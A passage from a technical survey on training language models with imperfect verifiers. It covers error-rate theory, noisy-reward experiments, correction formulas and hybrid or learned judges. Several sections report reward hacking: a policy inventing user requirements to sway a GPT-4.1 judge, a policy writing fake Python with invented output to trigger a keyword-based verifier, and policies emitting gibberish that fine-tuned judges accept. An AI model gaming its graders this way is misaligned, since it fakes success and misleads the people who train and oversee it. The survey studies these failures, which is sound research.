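The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. With GPT-4.1 judging the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

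In another experiment, a reasoning judge compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them individually, and the policy again learned to deceive it. The policy added requirements to its response as though the user had set them, and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real, which put the competing response at a disadvantage. On the benchmark's difficult general requests, this policy scored 86.2%, almost the same as OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%.

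## How much verifier error training can absorb

Every verifier described so far makes mistakes, but training often works anyway. How well it works depends partly on how often the verifier is wrong, but more on whether the policy can learn to cause the mistakes. Random errors mostly weaken the training signal. If the policy can find a kind of wrong answer that always passes, training may stall or destroy abilities the policy already had.

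### How two error rates become one number

Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, and nothing else about an answer affects its chance of a wrong verdict. Its recall is then 1 − b, and subtracting the false-positive rate gives Youden's index:

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. One that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J.

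If the policy solves a problem with probability p, right answers earn an average reward of 1 − b and wrong ones earn a. The average over all rollouts is m = a + Jp. Subtracting this mean gives the average advantages, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

right answers: (1 − b) − m = J(1 − p)

wrong answers: a − m = −Jp

With accurate scoring, these would be 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply both by J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation s, which the errors also change. In a large group, s is √(m(1 − m)), and the average advantages of right and wrong answers differ by J/s.

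J can vary widely between real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two verifiers that Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured on MATH-500 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its J was about 0.50.

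The ranking can change in another subject. In Huang and colleagues' tests on general science, math-verify recognised only 47% of right answers, so its J was at most 0.47. The judge would be slightly better if it kept its J of 0.50, but nobody has shown that its error rates would stay the same in science. Even if they did, the Qwen-Math checker, with a recall of 58%, could still have a higher J.

The table applies the formulas to these verifiers, assuming that math-verify accepts no wrong answers in science.

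| Verifier | J | J/s if the policy is right 25% of the time | J/s if it is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0.90 | 2.15 | 1.91 |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| math-verify, general science | 0.47 | 1.46 | 0.98 |

Because of the division by s, the gap depends on s as well as J. On hard problems, a checker whose only errors are false negatives accepts few answers, which makes s small and the advantages large. If two verifiers have the same J, but one makes only false negatives and the other only false positives, the first gives the larger gap when the policy is right less than half the time, and the second does when it is right more than half the time.

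### Learning, drift and decline

Rad and colleagues used this gap to predict how accuracy changes during training. In the simplest version of their model, w is the probability of a wrong answer and η is the learning rate:

rate of change of w = −η × (J/s) × [w(1 − w)]²

Every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is negative, they come to dominate, and if it is zero, the policy drifts without improving on average. The last factor makes learning slow on problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

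In this model, random errors slow learning but don't change its final result. A J of 0.5 would roughly double the number of steps needed to reach that result.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped accurate verdicts at random, independently for each rollout, and trained the model five times at each setting. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

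| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results support the predicted directions. They can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up, because all the runs stopped after 1,410 steps.

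In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues' formula for the gap offers a better explanation of this than the one they give. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, J/s is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, because many groups are silent, but it has the same direction. Rad and colleagues instead connect the finding with a result about the end of training, when errors shrink more slowly if the verifier makes false negatives. That would make false negatives more harmful, the opposite of what they measured.

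The same reasoning may explain the apparently contradictory result in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, which trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. Accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives. GSM8K problems are much easier for such models. In Palandye and colleagues' experiment, for instance, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 54% with an outcome reward. Above 50%, false negatives do more harm than false positives under the formula.

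That study also found that the loss from verifier errors persisted when the researchers sampled many more rollouts per problem. This suggests that more computation does not make up for a poor verifier, but it does not directly test the prediction about longer training. Larger groups of rollouts estimate the average advantages more precisely, but J has already reduced those averages.

### Why experiments with random errors disagree

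Other researchers have flipped verdicts at random, and their conclusions range from almost no harm to severe losses. The table shows some of their results. The scores from Plesner and colleagues are average rewards from accurate tests, multiplied by 100, and the other scores are accuracies.

| Study and policy | Verdicts flipped | J | Accurate rewards | With flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Whole questions, 40% | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
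| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Whole groups, 30% | 0.4 | 89.0 | about 87 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Single rollouts, 10% | 0.8 | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Single rollouts, 30% of wrong and 40% of right answers | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Single rollouts, 30% of wrong and 40% of right answers | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 |

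Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, flipped all the rewards for a chosen share of questions. Their Qwen model started at 4.8% on MATH-500 and achieved nearly all the usual improvement with 40% of questions flipped. With 50% flipped, J was zero and the model learned nothing, so the gains at 40% are unlikely to have come from whatever lets some Qwen models improve under random rewards.

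In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained on 374 short Python problems from MBPP and used the share of unit tests passed as the reward. When they flipped whole groups, the average score stayed within one point of the accurate run at rates up to 20%. It was about two points lower at 30% and fell substantially at rates of 40% and above. The title is stronger than these results justify, because the validation set had only 90 problems and the 95% interval for the difference at 20% ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

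Flipping a whole group does relatively little harm because it reverses every advantage exactly. With a flip probability of f, the advantages are correct with probability 1 − f and reversed with probability f, so on average a fraction 1 − 2f of each remains, which equals J. At a flip probability of 30%, for instance, 40% remains. The flips were also redrawn whenever a problem came up again, so no problem was permanently misgraded.

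Flipping single rollouts at a rate of 10% lowered the final score more than flipping 20% of whole groups. One probable reason is that independent flips can create false differences within unanimous groups. If all eight answers in a group are right, flipping the whole group still gives every rollout the same reward, so the advantages remain zero. With independent flips at 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one verdict changes. If exactly one does, that right answer gets an advantage of −2.65. All-correct groups become more common as the policy improves. When Plesner and colleagues flipped single test results instead of whole rollouts, the final score was lower still, at 85.2.

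They also tried different rates for false positives and false negatives, but made one random decision for all the right answers in a group and another for all the wrong ones. If only one decision produced errors, every rollout got the same reward and the group provided no training signal. If both did, the advantages were reversed. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the chances of these outcomes, so the experiment could not show which kind of error is worse.

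*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) flipped the rewards of single rollouts and found that scores fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The training setup may explain part of the drop. Gupta and Joshi point out that the runs had a fixed length, penalized drift from the starting model and did not clip large updates. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noisy rewards by about six points.

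The drift penalty matters because random errors weaken the reward's effect but not the penalty's. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with such a penalty, training settles at a lower accuracy when the rewards contain errors. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion, so their claim that errors change only the speed of training applies to training without the penalty.

The size of this loss depends on the penalty's weight, β. El Mansouri and colleagues' formula can be applied to a policy that starts at 20% accuracy and a verifier that makes each kind of error 25% of the time. When β is 1, the final accuracy is about 68% with accurate rewards and 41% with the faulty verifier. When β is 0.1, both exceed 99.9%. The formula assumes that every update fully optimises the objective, which real training doesn't do, but it suggests that a weak penalty alone can't explain large losses.

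None of this explains why one model lost 0.2 points and another lost 27 at the same J in the same study. Lv and colleagues' Llama model collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was 0.4. J therefore predicts the direction of learning better than the size of the loss, and no single error rate is safe for every model.

Real judges fit the theory less well. Gupta and Joshi cite results from Yan and colleagues in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 81% accuracy gives a J of 0.62. In theory, random errors at that level should only slow learning. But judges' errors are often not random, and the policy can change how often they occur.

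### Errors that follow a pattern

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error depends only on whether the answer is right, so its rate stays constant during training. A systematic error depends on something in the problem or the response, such as a format or keyword. The policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature, so the error rate can change during training.

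They studied both kinds on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, generated with Reasoning Gym. Because a program supplied every correct answer, they could plant chosen errors in the training reward and still track the oracle reward, the reward an exact check would give. They trained each policy for 500 steps on new problems, then tested it on 500 more problems.

| Planted error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
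|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula style | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers less than 10% from the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
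| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues classify most of the outcomes as delay, plateau or collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused a delay, in which the oracle reward rose more slowly but ended near the level reached with an accurate verifier. This description fits one run poorly, because OLMo, trained with a verifier that randomly rejected half of its right answers, was still 13.5 points behind.

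A policy can avoid a systematic false negative by changing how it writes. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response that a program identified as English, so at first it accepted almost no correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words, which caused the program to misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic. If the verifier rejects every answer in one subject, changing how it writes doesn't help the policy, and it gets no useful signal from that subject.

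Systematic false positives were more damaging. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every rollout then received a reward, so training did little to make the policy more exact, and accuracy plateaued. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" also plateaued, having learned to begin with the word and then usually continue with sound arithmetic.

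The Qwen policy collapsed when trained with the word "python" as the trigger. It solved only 0.6% of the problems, compared with 20.6% before training and 85.6% for the policy trained with an accurate verifier. It had learned to write what looked like Python code, which it could not run, followed by an invented output. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved only 4.0% at least once, compared with 86.2% before training.

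J can still detect these failures when calculated on the policy's current outputs. A verifier that accepts every response containing "python" has a positive J at the start, because most responses don't contain the word. Once every response contains it, the verifier accepts all answers and J is zero. A measurement made before training would miss this drop.

J also helps explain what happened when the trigger worked only some of the time. If the verifier accepts all right answers containing "python" and half of the wrong ones, J among those responses is 0.5, so the policy still gains by getting the sum right. In that experiment, the policies did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with an accurate verifier. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, J among those responses was only 0.2. Training was much slower, and the Qwen policy began to collapse before recovering after about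 100 steps.

### Why some triggers cause a plateau and others a collapse

Rewarding a word reinforces whatever the policy usually does when it writes that word. Egashira and colleagues measure this with each trigger's conditional advantage. They score a sample of rollouts with the exact check, calculate each rollout's advantage, and average the advantages of the rollouts that contain the trigger. A positive result means those rollouts are better than average.

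Suppose a group of eight answers contains four right ones, each with an accurate advantage of +1, and four wrong ones, each with an accurate advantage of −1. Two of the right answers begin with "Certainly", so the word has a conditional advantage of +1 in this group. Two of the wrong answers contain "python", so its conditional advantage is −1.

If the verifier accepts everything containing "python", it accepts six rollouts. Each gets an advantage of +0.58, and the other two get −1.73, so the update reinforces the invented code as strongly as the right answers. If the verifier instead accepts everything containing "Certainly", no verdict in this group changes. The word still becomes more common because it accompanies right answers, but it does harm only later, when it also appears in wrong answers and the verifier accepts them.

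The other deciding factor is how often the policy writes the trigger before training, since it can't learn to exploit a phrase it never writes. Egashira and colleagues tested both factors by training 51 versions of OLMo, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
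|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", the policy repeated the prompt's instructions and never gave an answer. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was less common, and it disappeared as the policy learned to solve the sums. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau even when they were fairly rare, because they spread along with right answers. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of responses at the start, so the experiment doesn't show how rare a trigger must be to be harmless.

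The same faulty verifier can therefore affect two models differently. A small instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did not harm it. Accepting approximate answers only made the other models plateau, but it made this one worse under most of the tolerances tested. The model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to improve it.

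Reducing false positives can make the outcome worse. A verifier that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors at the start of training than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to lower final accuracy, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range rewards a policy for consistently guessing too high or too low, whereas a two-sided range is centred on the correct answer.

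Longer training can't reliably repair these failures, but occasional accurate rewards can help. With the exact check on one step in ten, learning was delayed instead of plateauing. Preventing the "python" collapse required the exact check on every second step. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both verifiers.

### Correcting for known error rates

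If errors are random and the designer knows their rates, a formula can restore the correct average reward. El Mansouri and colleagues adapted one from research on mislabelled training data. It replaces the verifier's reward r with

corrected reward = (r − a)/J

Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, so J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. An accepted answer gets a reward of (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.5 = −0.4. Right answers then average 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. These averages match those from a perfect verifier, although individual verdicts can still be wrong.

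They tested the correction on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the accuracy of two small models under random errors.

| Wrong accepted / right rejected | J | Qwen3 0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3 0.6B, corrected | Llama 3.2 1B, uncorrected | Llama 3.2 1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 1.0 | 74.3% | not needed | 65.7% | not needed |
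| 5% / 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20% / 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30% / 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped every time, but when one pair of error rates applies to all problems, it only multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*. Subtracting *a* from every reward has no effect on the advantages, because Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean anyway. With a *J* of 0.5, the correction doubles the advantages. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

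The corrected Llama model sometimes beat the one trained on accurate rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, which helps a model generalise. But the accurate run may just have needed larger updates or a weaker drift penalty. A fair test would tune those settings for the uncorrected runs too.

The formula has no effect under ordinary GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the multiplication. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore estimate what the standard deviation would have been without errors and divide by that instead. With 20% of wrong answers accepted and 10% of right ones rejected, this change raised Qwen's accuracy from 75.7% to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% it reached with accurate rewards.

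They tested the method on real errors by using existing reward models as verifiers. They estimated the verifiers' error rates on a held-out fifth of the training problems, after altering the correct answers in half of the examples. With Dr. GRPO, the correction improved accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On a set of programming problems, it added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

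Some of these results are hard to reconcile with the theory. The AceMath reward model had an estimated J of 0.59 and a Llama-based one had 0.46, yet both policies did better with the Llama-based model. This may be because altered reference answers don't resemble the mistakes a policy makes. With ordinary GRPO, the simple formula, which should change nothing, lowered accuracy by 3.7 points with one reward model and raised it by 0.8 with the other. If these differences are due to chance variation between runs, the full method's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points under GRPO are not clearly larger than that variation.

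Cai and colleagues developed two corrections. A backward correction adjusts the rewards using both error rates, but becomes unstable when J is small. A forward correction reweights the updates and needs only the false-negative rate, which can be estimated during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects.

Gupta and Joshi report that when they planted false negatives that depended on the answer's format, training with the forward correction led to a score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The planted errors also damaged skills outside the training task. A Llama model trained without correction dropped from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

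Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, which is why the forward one failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers. Neither El Mansouri and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues has tested their methods against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. The rate of such errors changes during training, so an initial estimate soon becomes wrong, and re-estimating would help only briefly. Once every wrong answer passes, J is zero, so the formula divides by zero and the rewards contain no information to recover.

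## Choosing and combining verifiers

The fairest way to compare verifiers is to train the same policy with each one and test the resulting models. Such experiments are much rarer than accuracy tests because each verifier needs its own training run. Few researchers repeat their runs, but the results so far suggest that the choice of verifier matters most when answers are hard to compare. A policy trained with a language-model judge typically scores a point or two higher than one trained with rules on problems with short answers. When the answers are long formulas, the verifier can determine whether the policy learns much at all.

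### Adding a judge to a rule-based checker

A hybrid verifier passes each answer to a programmatic checker and sends only the rejected ones to a language-model judge. The judge can recover right answers that the checker rejected, but it can't correct the checker's false positives, and it adds some of its own. If the checker accepts a share r of right answers, and the judge accepts a share q of the right answers it receives, the hybrid's recall is r + (1 − r)q. In general science, where math-verify accepted 47% of right answers, a judge that accepted 60% of the rest would raise recall to 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.6, or about 79%.

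Huang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems, using math-verify alone and then several hybrids. The table shows each verifier's precision and recall, measured on another model's answers before training, and the policy's best scores. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks, including the 2024 AIME.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Average score | AIME 2024 | Reward hacking |
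|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | | 41.0 | 0.3 | |
| math-verify alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 | 15.3 | No |
| With untrained DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 | 20.4 | No |
| With R1-Distill-Verifier 1.5B | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 | 17.8 | From about step 450 |
| With General-Verifier 1.5B | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 | 18.4 | No |
| With xVerify 3B | 99.2% | 97.7% | not reported | 21.7 | No |

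The untrained judge raised the average by 2.3 points, and the gap did not close as training continued. Almost two thirds of the gain came from AIME and Minerva. AIME answers are whole numbers that any checker can parse, so the judge must have helped by giving the policy better rewards on the training problems.

R1-Distill-Verifier, the fine-tuned version of that judge, raised the hybrid's recall, but the policy's best average was only 55.6, and its performance later collapsed. Huang and colleagues measured an oracle reward at each checkpoint by having GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions. At about step 450, the training reward rose sharply above the oracle reward, which then fell steeply. The policy had learned to output the single symbols and gibberish described earlier.

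Fine-tuning may not be the only reason. In the accuracy tests, the untrained judge's prompt told it to reject nonsensical answers, while the prompt in the published examples of R1-Distill-Verifier's mistakes did not. The untrained judge was also vulnerable, accepting 23.6% of empty symbols in a separate test, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was not strong enough to exploit it.

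They repeated the comparison on Skywork-OR1, a second mathematics set, and on WebInstruct-Verified, a general-science set. For the science runs, they tested the policy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

| Training set | Before training | math-verify alone | With General-Verifier | With R1-Distill-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
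| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The hybrid with General-Verifier beat the rules on all three sets, which is better evidence than any single run. Its largest gain, 3.6 points in science, was about seven of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. With R1-Distill-Verifier, the policy hacked the reward every time, starting at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 in science. Its best score in science was slightly below its starting point.

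The discriminative xVerify judge held up much better. Its training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward for all 550 steps. The policy's AIME score was the highest in the table, but it had moved from 18.6 to 16.2 and then up to 21.7 within the last 250 steps, so a lead of 1.3 points means little. The lack of reward hacking is more informative, though it comes from one run with one policy.

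TinyV is also a hybrid. It supplements a rule-based checker with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge trained to recognise correct answers that the checker has rejected. Xu and colleagues report that it raised pass rates on mathematics benchmarks by up to 10%.

### When answers are complex expressions

The case for a judge is much stronger when answers are matrices, sets or piecewise functions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) presents the Principia Collection, which contains 248,748 synthetic graduate-level problems with such answers. The paper reports that math-verify could fail to match −4ni with −4in, or two products that differed only in the letter used for the index.

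To find out whether a judge would do better, the researchers collected 200 answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. Math-verify alone had accepted half of them, and o3 alone had accepted the other half. Two people labelled each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 whose two labels matched. o3 was right in 94.05% of these cases and math-verify in the other 5.95%.

o3's 94% accuracy applies only to answers on which the two verifiers disagreed, so it isn't an estimate of o3's accuracy in general. The test does show that rule-based verifiers can produce false positives on complex expressions. Of the 93 answers in the final set that math-verify had accepted, 88 were wrong. The equal split between the two kinds of disagreement was deliberate, so it can't be used to estimate how common these false positives are.

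Aggarwal and colleagues then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with three verifiers, first on DeepScaleR, where most answers are short, and then on the Principia Collection. The table gives the model's average score over eight tests, which was 13.3 before training.

| Verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
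| General-Verifier 1.5B | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30.5 | 31.8 |

On DeepScaleR, replacing the rule-based checker with a large judge added less than two points. On the Principia Collection, the same change added more than 15 points, because the policy learned little from math-verify's verdicts.

Training with General-Verifier left the policy worse than before, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 12.5 to 0.4. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. But General-Verifier had agreed with the human labels in 83% of the disputed cases, and random errors in the other 17% should only slow learning. Reward hacking is a more likely explanation, because General-Verifier tends to accept one of Zhao and colleagues' empty replies. Confirming this would require an oracle reward from the run itself.

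The large judge may also have had an advantage on the Principia problems, because gpt-oss-120b generated the reference answers. It attempted each problem eight times and compared its own answers. The researchers kept only the problems for which at least five answers matched. The set therefore favours problems on which gpt-oss-120b can recognise equivalent answers.

A designer may be able to avoid problems whose answers are complex expressions. Aggarwal and colleagues generated problems on the same topics with numerical or multiple-choice answers. Training on numerical answers gave an average score of 31.2, close to the 31.8 from complex expressions, while multiple choice gave only 25.2. On the tests that required complex expressions, numerical training was about two points behind. For most purposes, then, asking for a number could remove the need for a large judge with little loss in performance.

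### Verifying answers across subjects

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) created the judge General-Verifier and the WebInstruct-Verified questions for *General-Reasoner*. They took about 230,000 questions from educational websites, in subjects including physics, finance and history, and trained General-Verifier on verdicts from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

On 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, General-Verifier accepted 78.7% and a checker based on math-verify accepted 22.2%. The checker did worst on lists and free text. The difference was large in physics and engineering, and smaller in economics, where many questions are multiple choice. General-Verifier was trained on Gemini's verdicts, so this test favours it somewhat.

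The judge made much less difference in training. Ma and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for 120 steps with each verifier.

| Benchmark | Rules | General-Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (14 subject areas) | 58.1 | 60.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.9 | 39.4 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, 285 fields) | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| Mathematics average | 50.0 | 50.4 |

The MMLU-Pro score levelled off at about 58% by step 60 with rules but kept rising with the judge, so longer training might have widened the gap.

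In a longer run with General-Verifier, the same model's MMLU-Pro score rose from 51.6% to 62.8%. It improved in every subject, with gains ranging from 3.2 points in law to 15.8 in philosophy. Ma and colleagues didn't repeat this run with a rule-based verifier, so the judge's contribution to these gains is unknown.

A judge may be valuable largely because it makes more questions usable for training. Ma and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on all subjects, and it scored 39.5 on SuperGPQA, compared with 35.6 when trained on mathematics alone. Its mathematics average was also higher, at 53.9 compared with 48.6. A seven-billion-parameter model also improved in general subjects but lost 0.6 points in mathematics.

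### Training the judge on the policy's own answers

A judge trained on other models' answers may grade the policy's answers poorly. Aggarwal and colleagues addressed this by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on answers from the policy it would later grade, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They sampled 16 responses to each problem, had gpt-oss-120b label them right or wrong, and selected a balanced set of 18,774 examples. Before training the policy, they trained the judge on these examples by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label. They did not update the judge afterwards.

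The policy was trained on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers math-verify could not reliably check. The table gives its average accuracy on five competitions after training with judges that received the reference answer and with judges that didn't. Its average before training was 35.2.

| Verifier | With the reference answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 35.7 | not possible |
| General-Verifier 1.5B | 37.7 | not tested |
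| Qwen3 1.7B, prompted | 40.7 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.2 | 43.4 |

The trained judge gave the best results in both columns. On a different set of 3,000 problems, which math-verify could check, the policy scored 39.6 with rules and 40.9 with the trained judge and reference answers. The judge's advantage was 7.6 points on hard-to-check answers and 1.2 on easy-to-check ones, the same pattern as in the Principia experiment.

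The judge had to be trained on responses from the right model. When it had no reference answers, the policy scored 41.1 with a judge trained on a Llama model's responses and 40.4 with one trained on a larger Qwen3 model's responses, compared with 41.9 with the same judge and no special training. Each trained judge had become more accurate on responses from the model it trained on, but this improvement didn't carry over to the policy's responses.

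The judge's size also mattered. When the judge was another copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, training it on its own responses hardly improved its accuracy, and the policy did slightly worse than with the untrained judge. These competitions have only about 30 questions each, so differences of one or two points between policies could be due to chance. The gap between the large trained judge and rules is less likely to be.

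For tasks without a correct answer, Aggarwal and colleagues had the 1.7-billion-parameter model compare pairs of its own responses to general user requests. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of such requests, rose from 37.5% to 43.9%. Using a strong conventional reward model instead gave 43.0%. GPT-4o decided the winners, and the earlier experiments with deceptive essays showed that a model judge doesn't always prefer the better response.

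### Combining rules with graded scores

A hybrid verifier still returns only 0 or 1, so some groups give no training signal because all their rollouts get the same verdict. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes HERO, which uses a reward model's scores to distinguish between rollouts with the same verdict. Its checker is a version of math-verify, and its reward model is AceMath-7B-RM, which rates mathematical solutions on a continuous scale.

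HERO divides each group into accepted and rejected rollouts, then rescales the reward model's scores within each part:

rejected: reward = −α + 2α × n

accepted: reward = 1 − β + 2β × n

Here n is 0 for the lowest-scoring rollout in that part and 1 for the highest. With α and β both set to 0.05, rejected rollouts get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer therefore can't rank above an accepted one, no matter how high its reward-model score is.

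Even with the small range, the reward model can have a large influence when the checker rejects every rollout in a group. In a group with four accepted and four rejected rollouts, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the reward model can change an advantage by only about 0.1 in either direction. But if the checker rejects all eight, and the reward model gives four of them its highest score and four its lowest, the rewards are 0.05 and −0.05. Ordinary GRPO divides these by their standard deviation, which produces advantages of +1 and −1, so the reward model has as much influence as the checker has in an evenly split group.

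Tao and colleagues tested HERO on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning. They used 2,000 training problems that rules could check and 2,000 that rules could not. Each cell in the table gives the average score on four benchmarks with easily checked answers, then the average on two with hard-to-check answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

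| Reward | Trained on easily checked answers | Trained on answers that are hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 / 54.6 | 55.1 / 53.7 |
| Rules alone | 58.3 / 57.1 | 47.4 / 54.2 |
| HERO | 62.0 / 66.3 | 56.8 / 56.5 |

HERO had the best averages throughout, including with a weaker eight-billion-parameter model from another family. The graded scores helped more among rejected rollouts than among accepted ones. On one of the hard-to-check benchmarks, adding them only to rejected rollouts raised the score from 62.2 to 68.4, while adding them only to accepted ones raised it to 65.2. This is plausible because rejected rollouts include both right answers that the rules missed and partly successful attempts.

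HERO also multiplies the rewards by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is higher for problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Tao and colleagues report gains of 1.2 and 3.8 points from this step. But the weight is the same for every rollout in a group, so if they used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, it would cancel out and the gains would be due to chance.

Training on problems with easily checked answers gave better results than training on problems with hard-to-check answers, even on benchmarks whose answers are hard to check. Aggarwal and colleagues found the opposite with their trained judge. Their policy scored 43.2 after training on hard-to-check problems and 40.9 after training on easily checked ones. Problems with complex answers may be worth using only if the verifier can grade them well. A designer who has only rules is probably better off choosing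 problems that the rules can check.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

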